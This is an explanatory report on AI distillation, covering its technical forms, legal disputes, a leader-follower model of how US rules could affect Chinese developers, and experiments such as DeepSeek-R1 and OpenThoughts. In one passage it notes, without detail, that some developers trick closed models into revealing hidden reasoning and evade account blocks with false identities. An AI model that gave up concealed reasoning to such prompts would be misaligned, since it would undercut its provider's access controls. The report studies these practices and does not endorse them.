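# Whether training on frontier model outputs lets one country's AI rules affect AI development abroad

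## How the outputs of one AI model are used to train another

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies do this constantly, mostly with their own models, because a small student costs less to run than its large teacher and often works nearly as well. They can also distill a competitor's model, including one built in another country. If they do, that country's AI rules may have effects well outside its borders.

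Most of the evidence on this question concerns American models and Chinese developers. Weighing it requires knowing roughly how a company builds a large language model and at what point it can use another model's outputs.

### How a large language model is made

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. A long answer takes thousands of these steps.

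Training sets a model's weights, starting with a stage called pre-training. The developer runs an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. The resources to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

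Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects examples that pair a prompt with a good answer, and trains the model to imitate the answers. As in pre-training, the model learns to assign a higher probability to the next token in the text, but the texts are far fewer and more carefully chosen. Someone has to write the answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as highly labour-intensive, though less so now that developers are shifting to synthetic data, which is computer-generated training material. A stronger model is an obvious choice for generating this data.

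Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without worked solutions, so there is no teacher to copy. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on open methods of post-training. Developers had commonly scored a model's attempts with a second network that estimates what people would prefer, which the Tulu 3 team replaced with a simple checking program. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a small example from nanochat, a minimal chatbot project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Its reinforcement learning stage uses GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and the program extracts the final answer from each and awards 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. An update to the weights then makes the successful sequences of tokens more likely. The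 model has to succeed sometimes, because a batch of attempts that all score 0 provides no signal for the update.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements in AI came largely from bigger models and more data before January 2025, but have since come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Post-training is also the stage where another company's outputs are easiest to use.

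### From an answer to a training example

Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run the model, modify it or train on it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a chat website or an API, an interface that customers use to send queries to the model.

An API mostly returns text. The provider's servers compute a probability for every possible token at each step, but the customer normally receives only the chosen tokens. Many recent models also write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and many providers hide it or show only a summary.

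Turning a model's replies into training data takes little work. A company that wants its own model to get better at repairing faulty programs might gather a hundred thousand of them, send each one through the API with a request for a repair and an explanation, and save each reply with its prompt. If it is careful, it also runs the repaired programs and discards those that still fail. The remaining prompts and answers are already in the form that SFT requires, so the company can train on them as it would on examples written by people. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, says the word distillation now covers this practice, as well as using a stronger model to judge a weaker one's attempts.

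### Two meanings of distillation

Distillation used to mean something narrower. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to replace big, slow models with small ones that Google could afford to run for large numbers of users. They observed that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers carry information. A model classifying a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than "carrot", and the ratio reflects what the model has learned about which things look alike. The label "BMW" doesn't contain this information, so they trained the small model, or student, to match the large model's, or teacher's, whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

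One difficulty was that a good classifier is very confident. The informative numbers sit so close to zero that they hardly influence the training. The remedy was to soften them with a parameter called the temperature, $T$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score that the model computes for class $i$, and $q_i$ is the resulting probability. Normally $T$ is 1. Take an example the paper uses, a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. At $T = 20$ the same scores give the 3 about half the probability of the 2, and the 7 a little over a third. The order survives, and the numbers are now large enough to learn from. The student trains at the same high temperature by minimising the cross-entropy

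$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

where the $p_i$ are the teacher's probabilities and the $q_i$ the student's. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

This worked well on handwritten digits. A small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors on the test set, and the large teacher made 67. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the small network to match the teacher's soft targets, it made 74 errors. They then removed every 3 from the student's training material. After they corrected one number, the student's bias against the missing class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The student had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

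The term "distillation" has since come to be used more loosely. Toner (2026), the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, testified to a US Senate committee in April 2026 that one common use of distillation today is to make synthetic training data. In that context, she said, the word means prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another.

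Training on text, the newer sense of the term, loses information that the older sense kept. In the formula above, $p_i$ becomes 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token, so the sum reduces to $-\log q_i$ for that one token. This is ordinary SFT on machine-written examples. The text doesn't include the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives, which was the information illustrated by the garbage truck and the carrot. A developer can recover some of it by collecting many answers to the same prompt, since likelier answers turn up more often, but that means paying for many more queries. Less information is probably lost than the digit experiments suggest, because a page of worked solution contains a lot that a one-word label doesn't.

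Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* says that an outsider cannot secretly distil a closed model such as OpenAI's o1, because distillation needs access to the teacher's internals. That is true of distillation in the narrow sense. The article also correctly says that a student could still learn quite a bit from the teacher's answers to well-chosen prompts, which is distillation in the broad sense. The current disputes between American and Chinese companies are about the broad kind.

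### Why distillation differs from stealing a model

American politicians often describe distillation as theft, though literally stealing a model means copying its weights. In April 2026, for example, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Toner estimates that the weights of today's leading models probably fill a file of several terabytes, and a thief would have to get into the company's systems to reach it. A successful thief would have all the model's capabilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into building it, and could modify the model at will.

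Distillation can speed up or replace some phases of a competitor's model development, especially creating training data, but Toner says it works only as part of a larger training process. The competitor still needs a base model, processors and skilled engineers.

The difference between stealing a model's weights and training on its outputs also matters for regulation. A thief who has the weights needs nothing more from the company that made them, and nobody can recall the copy. A developer that relies on outputs has only the answers to the questions it asked, from the model on sale at the time. To learn from the next model, it has to query that model, and by then the provider may have closed its account or a government may have prohibited the sale.

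Sokhansanj finds that no part of American intellectual property law fits distillation well. Copyright does not cover text without a sufficient human contribution, and trade secret law protects only what the owner makes a reasonable effort to keep secret, while providers give ordinary outputs to anyone with an account. Toner is a little more open to a trade secret claim, since using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Distillation often breaches the provider's terms of service, but that is a matter of contract. Sokhansanj sees clearer offences in how some developers get access, for example by using false identities or evading a block.

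### Who distils whom

Laboratories routinely distil their own models. Toner notes that Google makes its fast and cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and Quanta Magazine reports that Google, OpenAI and Amazon all sell distillation as a service. Academics also distil models from the major companies. Toner says most people in the field consider this legitimate as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial rival.

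American companies have also trained models on each other's outputs. The best-known admission came from Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI and was suing OpenAI over its change from a non-profit into a for-profit company. On 30 April 2026, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, he conceded that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). He added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" (quoted in Sokhansanj). A jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but distillation was a side issue in the case.

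This testimony supports only limited conclusions. Musk's admission is credible because he had nothing obvious to gain by it, but once he had made it, he had reason to call the practice normal. His answer was also vague. Asked why he had used OpenAI to train xAI's models, he replied that it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Validating a model can mean only comparing its answers with another model's, which is very different from training on those answers. How much xAI trained on OpenAI's models, if at all, remains unclear, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*.

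The main American developers in this subject are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google (Gemini). They sell access to their most capable models but don't publish the weights. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax, and Z.AI (GLM), all of which have published the weights of at least some of their models. Each of the three American companies has accused Chinese firms of distilling its models in violation of its terms of service.

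### Lag, and the kinds of rule at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and a follower is a developer whose best model is less capable than frontier models. The follower's lag is the time since a frontier model first reached the follower's current level. For example, if a follower's best model is released in October and matches the level frontier models first reached in March, the lag is seven months.

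Governments and companies can intervene in several ways. A chip control limits foreign developers' ability to import advanced AI processors or rent them remotely. An access rule is a law, order or company policy on who may query a model or what the model reveals. A pacing rule slows the development of frontier models or delays their release.

Any of these rules could affect a foreign developer directly, as a chip control does when it leaves the developer short of processors. A rule could also affect foreign developers indirectly, through distillation. If they train on the outputs of models the rule governs, it could change how fast they advance.

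## What would have to be true for a national rule to act through model outputs

Suppose an American law delayed the next generation of frontier models by a year. The claim that Chinese developers would then slow down too, for lack of new answers to train on, has four premises, as do similar claims about other rules:

1. Followers gain materially from the outputs of frontier models.
2. The rule changes which outputs they can get, or when they can get them.
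3. They cannot replace what they lose.
4. No other effect of the rule cancels the result.

All four have to hold, and evidence could count against each of them.

The cleanest way to test for a material gain would be to compare two training runs that differ only in whether the data include a frontier model's answers. If the two models are equally good, the answers contributed nothing. A developer that kept up with its rivals without using American outputs would also be strong evidence against a material gain, though outsiders can rarely verify what a company trained on. A small gain isn't enough, because almost any well-written text teaches a language model something, and a developer that owed 1% of its yearly progress to American answers would hardly notice losing them.

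A rule may also fail to change what followers receive. After a ban, they might buy the same answers through resellers or accounts under false names, at about the old price. Or the rule might apply only to models that companies keep in-house, whose answers followers could never get anyway.

Whether followers can replace lost outputs is largely a question of cost. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, model a company that trains on a competitor's answers. The quality of its AI model is

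$$q = q_{max} - \frac{c}{n^t}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens it trains on, $t$ is between 0 and 1, so that each extra token helps less, and $c$ is smaller when the tokens teach more. A company that doesn't distil has the same ceiling, $q_{max}$, but it pays more for its tokens or gets worse ones. On these assumptions a developer that loses its teacher can still reach the same quality at a higher price. The premise fails if the extra cost is small, for instance because open-weight models, paid experts or RLVR can do nearly the same job.

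The last premise is the hardest to check because it covers everything else the rule might do. A ban could prompt the follower's government to pay for more research. If the American frontier slowed, researchers and investors could move abroad. If one could trace an acceleration among followers to the rule, the premise would be false in that case.

The predicted direction also depends on the kind of rule.

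| Rule | What changes for followers | Predicted effect through outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing rule | The frontier models they can query improve more slowly or arrive later | They have less to learn from, so they slow down |
| Access rule | They lose some or all of the answers that other customers still get | They fall further behind the frontier |
| Chip control | They have less computing power for their own research | Outputs become more valuable to them, and training on outputs recovers part of what the control cost them |

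Distillation therefore extends the reach of a pacing rule but weakens a chip control. Access rules and pacing rules can also interfere with each other. If an access rule cut followers off from everything the leader does, slowing the leader afterwards would not affect them.

### A simple model of a leader and a follower

A small calculation shows how large these effects could be. It is an illustration with assumed numbers, not an estimate. Let $L$ be the leader's capability score and $F$ the follower's, and let $L'$ and $F'$ be the rates at which the scores rise:

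$$L' = g, \qquad F' = a + k(L - F)$$

The leader improves at a pace $g$. The follower would improve at a pace $a$ on its own, but it also learns from the leader at a rate of $k$ times the gap between them. If $k$ is 0.5 a year and the gap is 10 points, learning adds 5 points a year. Once the follower catches up, it has nothing left to learn from the leader and improves only at pace $a$.

Scores are in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Let $g$ be 15 points a year, close to the 14.3 that *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates for OpenAI. Let the follower be seven months behind, the average Chinese lag since 2023 according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The gap is then 8.75 points.

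If the lag is steady, the follower also improves by 15 points a year. If 9 of those points come from its own work, the other 6 come from the gap, so $k$ is 6 divided by 8.75, or about 0.69.

Now suppose the leader slows to 10 points a year. The follower's pace doesn't change at first, because the gap is still 8.75 points. But as the gap shrinks, the follower has less to learn from. After a year the gap is about 5.1 points and the follower's pace has dropped to about 12.5 points a year. In the long run, the follower's pace approaches the leader's new pace of 10.

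If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up in about nine months and then improves by 9 points a year. While the leader was still improving, the follower gained the same 8.75 points in only seven months, because the gap stayed wide and the follower kept learning at the full rate.

The results change a good deal if the follower's own work supplies only 3 points a year, or all 15:

| | $a = 15$ | $a = 9$ | $a = 3$ |
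|---|---|---|---|
| Share of progress learned from the leader | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Learning rate $k$, per year | 0 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Pace one year after the leader slows to 10 | 15 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| Pace in the long run | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Time to draw level if the leader stops | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| Pace after drawing level | 15 | 9 | 3 |

In the opening example, where the delay lasts one year, a follower with $a = 9$ would pass the best American model on sale before the year was over, but a follower with $a = 3$ would still be behind when the new models arrived.

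*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of treaties to pause frontier AI, builds on the same equation. Gan proves that a follower overtakes a leader that moves more slowly than the follower's own research, if both continue long enough, but never overtakes one that moves at least as fast. With $a = 12$ in the example above, a leader that slowed to 10 would lose its lead after about 32 months.

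Gan's full version also drops the assumption that $a$ is constant and lets the follower's own research speed up as it gains computing power and capability. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. If both first stand still for a year while their stocks of chips grow, the follower needs only 8.6 months. The simple version therefore probably understates how fast a follower would catch up during a long stop.

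### A steady lag fits several explanations

Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones, and some people take this as evidence of distillation. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that a few months' delay between distilling an American model and releasing a Chinese one explains the pattern better than independent innovation does.

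The lag alone can't support this conclusion. All three columns of the table start from the same steady seven-month lag, including the one where the follower learns nothing from the leader. Two developers that improve at the same speed stay the same distance apart, whatever the reason for their speed. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that the gap will hold steady because of computing power. It cites reports that Chinese companies spent around a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. It puts China only three to six months behind because both countries split their chips among many companies, and the lag depends on how much computing power a single project can gather.

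Gan's calculations also show that the lag behind an advancing leader doesn't reveal how much a follower learns from it. A follower can stay six months behind whether it learns a lot from the leader or a little. Once the leader halts, the follower catches up in 12 months if 81% of its progress came from the leader, 7.6 months if 41% did, and 6 months if none did.

A change in the leader's pace would distinguish the two cases. In the illustrative model, if the leader permanently slowed to 10 points a year, the lag would shrink from seven months to under two with $a = 9$, but only to about six with $a = 3$, because a follower that depends heavily on the leader slows down with it.

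Gan also works backwards from an assumed catch-up time to estimate how much of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader. If the follower takes 12 months to catch a halted leader, that share is 94, 80 or 58% for a lead of four, six or eight months. These percentages rest on judgments rather than measurements, because Gan takes both the 12 months and the range of leads from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Nobody has observed a follower catching a halted leader, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative.

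### Distillation and other ways of learning from the leader

The learning rate $k$ covers everything a follower gains from the leader being ahead, and training on the leader's outputs is only one part. Economists call such unpaid benefits spillovers. A follower can read the leader's published research or hire its engineers. It can also put money into an approach that the leader has already proved will work. scaling01 lists this proof among the possible reasons for the recent Chinese gains, since the frontier shows the general direction in which to improve. The list also includes public benchmarks, because developers can train for the skills they test. Toner told the Senate committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is far from the only reason they can follow so quickly.

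Closing the output channel therefore removes only part of $k$. If outputs make up half of it, a complete and effective ban would immediately cut the follower's pace from 15 points a year to 12 with $a = 9$, or to 9 with $a = 3$. As the gap widened, the follower would have more to learn from papers, hiring and other remaining channels, so its pace would climb slowly back towards 15. In both cases the lag would settle at 14 months instead of seven.

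So in this model, an access rule delays followers without lowering their long-run pace. A pacing rule lowers that pace, and it acts through every part of $k$, because a slower frontier also produces fewer new methods to publish and fewer feats to imitate. Followers could therefore slow down after an American pacing rule even if none of them had ever distilled a model. To attribute the slowdown to model outputs, one would have to show what share of $k$ those outputs make up.

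*America First*, a Substack essay suggesting that the United States might be able to pace AI on its own, calls for a figure of this kind, the proportion of a foreign release that derives from the public capabilities of American models. If outputs account for half of $k$, they supply 20% of the follower's progress with $a = 9$ and 40% with $a = 3$. The essay describes its case as speculation without much empirical grounding.

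A chip control mainly reduces $a$. If it lowered $a$ from 9 to 6 and left $k$ unchanged, the follower's pace would drop to 12 points a year, then recover to 15 as the gap widened, and the lag would settle at ten and a half months. The control would make outputs more valuable in the sense that learning from the leader would supply 9 of the follower's 15 points a year instead of 6. In practice, $k$ would probably fall somewhat too, since a developer needs chips to train on outputs.

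In Gan's model, a follower that would take 12 months to erase a six-month lead needs about 0.6 months more after a 10% cut in either its own research or the rate at which it learns from the leader. The effects of larger changes differ more in the full version of the model, where halving the learning rate adds 2.9 months and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3. The learning rate covers all knowledge that passes from leader to follower, so a ban on distillation alone would delay the follower less than the 2.9-month figure suggests.

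### The released frontier and the internal one

For distillation, $L$ is the best model that customers can query, which may be much less capable than its developer's best model. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026 and the company launched it on 7 April, though the February version may have differed from the one launched. For at least those six weeks, no outsider could train on the model's answers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI races, similarly assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag.

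The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many measures. A rule that slows development would affect followers differently from one that delays release.

If a rule made every release wait three months, and companies had previously released their models as soon as they finished them, the released frontier would fall 3.75 points below where it would have been and then rise at 15 points a year as before. Followers would slow for a while, then return to their old pace. They would end up seven months behind the released frontier, as before, but ten months behind the internal one. A fixed delay therefore sets followers back only once. They would stay slower only if the released frontier kept improving more slowly, either because development had slowed or because the delays kept getting longer.

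Some of the other spillovers can happen before a model is released. An engineer who changes jobs knows about models that the old employer hasn't launched, and a published result can prove that something is possible months before anyone can buy it. A rule that delayed releases without slowing research would therefore block the output channel but leave some of the others open.

### When a follower is too far behind to learn

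The idea that followers learn in proportion to the gap is much older than language models. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, trace it to a 1966 paper by Nelson and Phelps on why some countries' productivity grows faster than others'. In their notation, $A_i$ is the productivity of country $i$ and $A_m$ that of the leading country:

$$\frac{A_i'}{A_i} = g_i + c_i\left(\frac{A_m}{A_i} - 1\right)$$

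Here $g_i$ is the growth the country would achieve alone, and $c_i$ is the speed at which it absorbs foreign technology. Both depend on how educated its people are. For small gaps, this equation is nearly the same as the one for $F'$ if $F$ and $L$ are the logarithms of productivity. Every follower eventually grows at the leader's rate, and Benhabib and Spiegel describe the leader as a "locomotive" that pulls the others along.

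*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) applies the extreme case, $a = 0$, to AI. It describes a country that has no AI industry of its own and imports the technology. The country converges on the global frontier at a speed that depends on its openness and its capacity to absorb what it imports. If the frontier stopped advancing, the country would keep getting closer to it but never quite reach it.

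In these equations a wider gap always means faster learning, which is why followers in the illustrative model recover their pace after an access rule. Benhabib and Spiegel also consider a version where distance gets in the way of learning:

$$\frac{A_i'}{A_i} = g_i + c_i\left(1 - \frac{A_i}{A_m}\right)$$

However far behind the country falls, the learning term can't exceed $c_i$. If $g_i + c_i$ is less than the leader's growth rate, the country keeps falling further behind. They tested both versions on the growth of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the version with the limit fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to grow as fast as the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 grew more slowly than the United States over the next 35 years.

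Evidence about schooling and national productivity is a weak guide to how fast AI developers learn, but the choice between the two equations matters for access rules. A follower with $a = 3$ has to gain 12 points a year from the leader to keep up. If the routes left open after a ban could never supply that much, the follower's lag would keep growing for as long as the leader kept its pace, instead of only doubling. How much a developer can learn from a distant frontier depends partly on whether a weak student model can use a much stronger teacher's answers, which laboratory experiments can test.

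## What a model can learn from another model's outputs

A developer that can query a stronger model can do more than copy its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, distinguishes four uses. All four work with text alone, so in principle any paying customer can try them.

### Four uses of a teacher

The simplest use of a teacher model is to generate training data, as in the earlier example of the faulty programs. The teacher can write the prompts too, for example by varying a few problems that people wrote. These datasets have grown quickly. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert puts Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million examples and about 10 billion tokens.

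A teacher can also supply chains of thought. A final answer contains little about how to reach it, so a developer that wants its student to reason collects the teacher's full reasoning and answers on hard problems, then trains the student to write both. Where a company hides the reasoning, some developers use prompts that trick the model into revealing it, according to CNAS. Lambert says developers have also turned more often to open-weight models, which show their full reasoning to anyone who runs them.

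The third use is cleaning data the developer already has. The teacher reads each document or worked solution and flags duplicates, errors and low-quality text, and the developer drops whatever it flags.

Finally, the teacher can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but some tasks need a more capable grader, and CNAS gives the example of translating an entire codebase into another programming language with every interconnected feature intact. Lambert estimates that having a human judge which of two answers is better costs between $1 and $10 or more, while having a model such as GPT-4o do it costs less than a cent.

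Cleaning and grading add none of the teacher's own text to the student's training data, so they probably leave few traces in the finished model.

### Matching probabilities and imitating text

How much a student can take from each answer depends on the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let $p_t(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, given all the text before it, and let $q_t(v)$ be the student's. Hinton's cross-entropy, added up over every position in an answer, is then

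$$L_{match} = -\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)\,\log q_t(v)$$

where the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the answer is 1,000 tokens long, the student learns from 100 million probabilities.

Imitating text uses only the tokens $y_t$ that the teacher actually wrote:

$$L_{text} = -\sum_t \log q_t(y_t)$$

That is 1,000 tokens for the same answer. Lambert derives this loss from the more ambitious goal of matching the teacher's probabilities for whole answers. That goal requires a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. The practical substitute is to pick one likely answer and treat it as the only one the teacher would give.

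A customer of a closed model can usually use only $L_{text}$, because the API doesn't reveal the teacher's next-token probabilities. Even if it did, matching those probabilities token by token would require both models to split text into the same tokens. If the teacher treats "distillation" as one token and the student treats it as three, their probabilities don't refer to the same things. Lambert gives this as one reason the method thrives within a single company's family of models.

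A third method, on-policy distillation, has become popular among developers with their own teachers. It addresses a weakness of imitation. A student that trains on the teacher's text has only seen answers that are going well. When it writes by itself, one odd token can lead it into unfamiliar territory, where it is more likely to make another mistake. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The loss is

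$$L_{on} = \sum_t \sum_v q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

averaged over many answers by the student. It is zero when the two models agree, and large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. In a related theory of how machines learn by imitation, the total error can grow with the square of the answer's length if the learner only watches the expert, but only in proportion to the length if the expert corrects the learner's own attempts. Lambert cautions that for language models this is more of an analogy than a theorem.

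| Method | Who writes the text | What the developer needs from the teacher | Usually possible through a closed API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Teacher, or an existing text | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position | No |
| Imitating text | Teacher | The text | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities for tokens in the student's text | No |

### Early imitation copied style better than knowledge

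In 2023 many people thought that imitation would soon erase the lead of closed models, because small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers looked almost as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this at the University of California, Berkeley, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned three base models, with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this data.

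About 70 crowd workers compared answers from a model trained to imitate ChatGPT with ChatGPT's own answers to 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on MMLU (exam questions), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions (facts), imitation models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse, however much imitation data they were trained on. Using a larger base model did improve scores.

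The imitators had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model without imitation training also used a list 13% of the time, and the imitator trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself used a list again 83% of the time when it answered a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and the crowd workers often failed to notice when confident answers were wrong.

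Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark and trained models on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark rose from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31, whereas training on broad conversations had lowered it to 15. The researchers concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it learned in pre-training, so improving the base model helps more than collecting more imitation data.

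This result, often cited against distillation, is more than three years old. The base models were weak by later standards, and casual conversations contain little of the long reasoning that developers now want from a teacher model. Training on reasoning data produced quite different results.

### DeepSeek-R1, with and without a teacher

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight reasoning model and several experiments on how models acquire reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) directly to the company's 671-billion-parameter base model, with no worked examples in post-training. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and simple rules rewarded correct answers in the right format. After 10,400 steps its score on AIME 2024, a difficult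 American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. Its answers grew longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

R1-Zero had no teacher during post-training, but it may have learned something from other models earlier. Guo and colleagues say that the web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, though they did not add these on purpose. They partly addressed this objection with a smaller experiment, in which they applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had post-trained by other means. So a model can learn to reason better without copying a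 reasoning model, although this one scored far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

Guo and colleagues then used the finished R1 to make 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. To compare this method with reinforcement learning, they trained two models from Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one to imitate R1 and the other through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

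| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 32B, imitation of R1 only | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

This is probably the best published evidence that training on another model's outputs can greatly improve a model. The imitator scored within about nine points of a teacher with 20 times as many parameters, while the model that learned without a teacher scored far lower. However, R1-Zero's score shows that the same kind of reinforcement learning works far better on a large base model. DeepSeek's researchers got no meaningful improvement on AIME when they tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters in early trials. A teacher may therefore matter most to developers with small base models, and the leading Chinese companies have larger ones.

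### Better data from a weaker teacher

Guo and colleagues didn't investigate which examples made the difference. Other teams did, some by using far fewer examples. The s1 and LIMO datasets each contain only about 1,000 hard, hand-picked problems, yet s1 still improved the model trained on it. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model much new mathematics, so this result fits the view that fine-tuning brings out abilities the base model already has.

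More examples help, though. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on reasoning data. In each experiment, they changed one step in the process of making the data, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

Their most surprising result is that a developer evidently can't tell from a model's benchmark score how much a student will learn from it. R1 beat Alibaba's smaller QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, another science test. Yet students trained on QwQ's answers scored higher than R1's students, by an average of 1.9 points with code questions and 2.6 with mathematics questions. Students of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 11 to 15 points below students of the other two.

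The experiments also tested ways to filter the training data. Keeping the questions that a language model rated hardest, or those it answered at greatest length, raised scores by 4% for mathematics and 6% for code compared with choosing questions at random. The models used for this, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, were cheap and far from the frontier. Removing bad answers didn't help. On mathematics questions, student models averaged 40.0 after a GPT model had verified the answers and 41.6 after the team had removed the same number at random.

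Guha and colleagues then scaled the best recipe up to 1.2 million examples, with QwQ as the teacher. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 on 12 tests, against 42.9 for the model of the same size that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Since R1 was nominally the stronger teacher, the improvement must have come from the rest of the recipe and a better match between teacher and student.

Score differences within one team's experiments are more reliable than differences across papers. For example, DeepSeek reports that its 7-billion-parameter distilled model scores 49.1% on GPQA Diamond, but Guha and colleagues measured 33.2% for the same model.

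### Teachers from the same family

A developer with full access to its teacher models can use on-policy distillation. In *MOPD* (2026), Ma, Wei and colleagues at Xiaomi and several universities started with a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They made three copies and used reinforcement learning to specialise one in mathematics, one in following instructions and one in software engineering. They then trained the original model on all three subjects, with the relevant specialist acting as the teacher and scoring every token the model generated.

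On a scale where the original model scores 0 and the specialists score 1, on-policy distillation reached 0.94, reinforcement learning on all three subjects at once reached 0.88, and imitating the specialists' text reached 0.82. The on-policy student needed about 25,000 to 30,000 examples to match its teacher in instruction following and software engineering, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 to come close.

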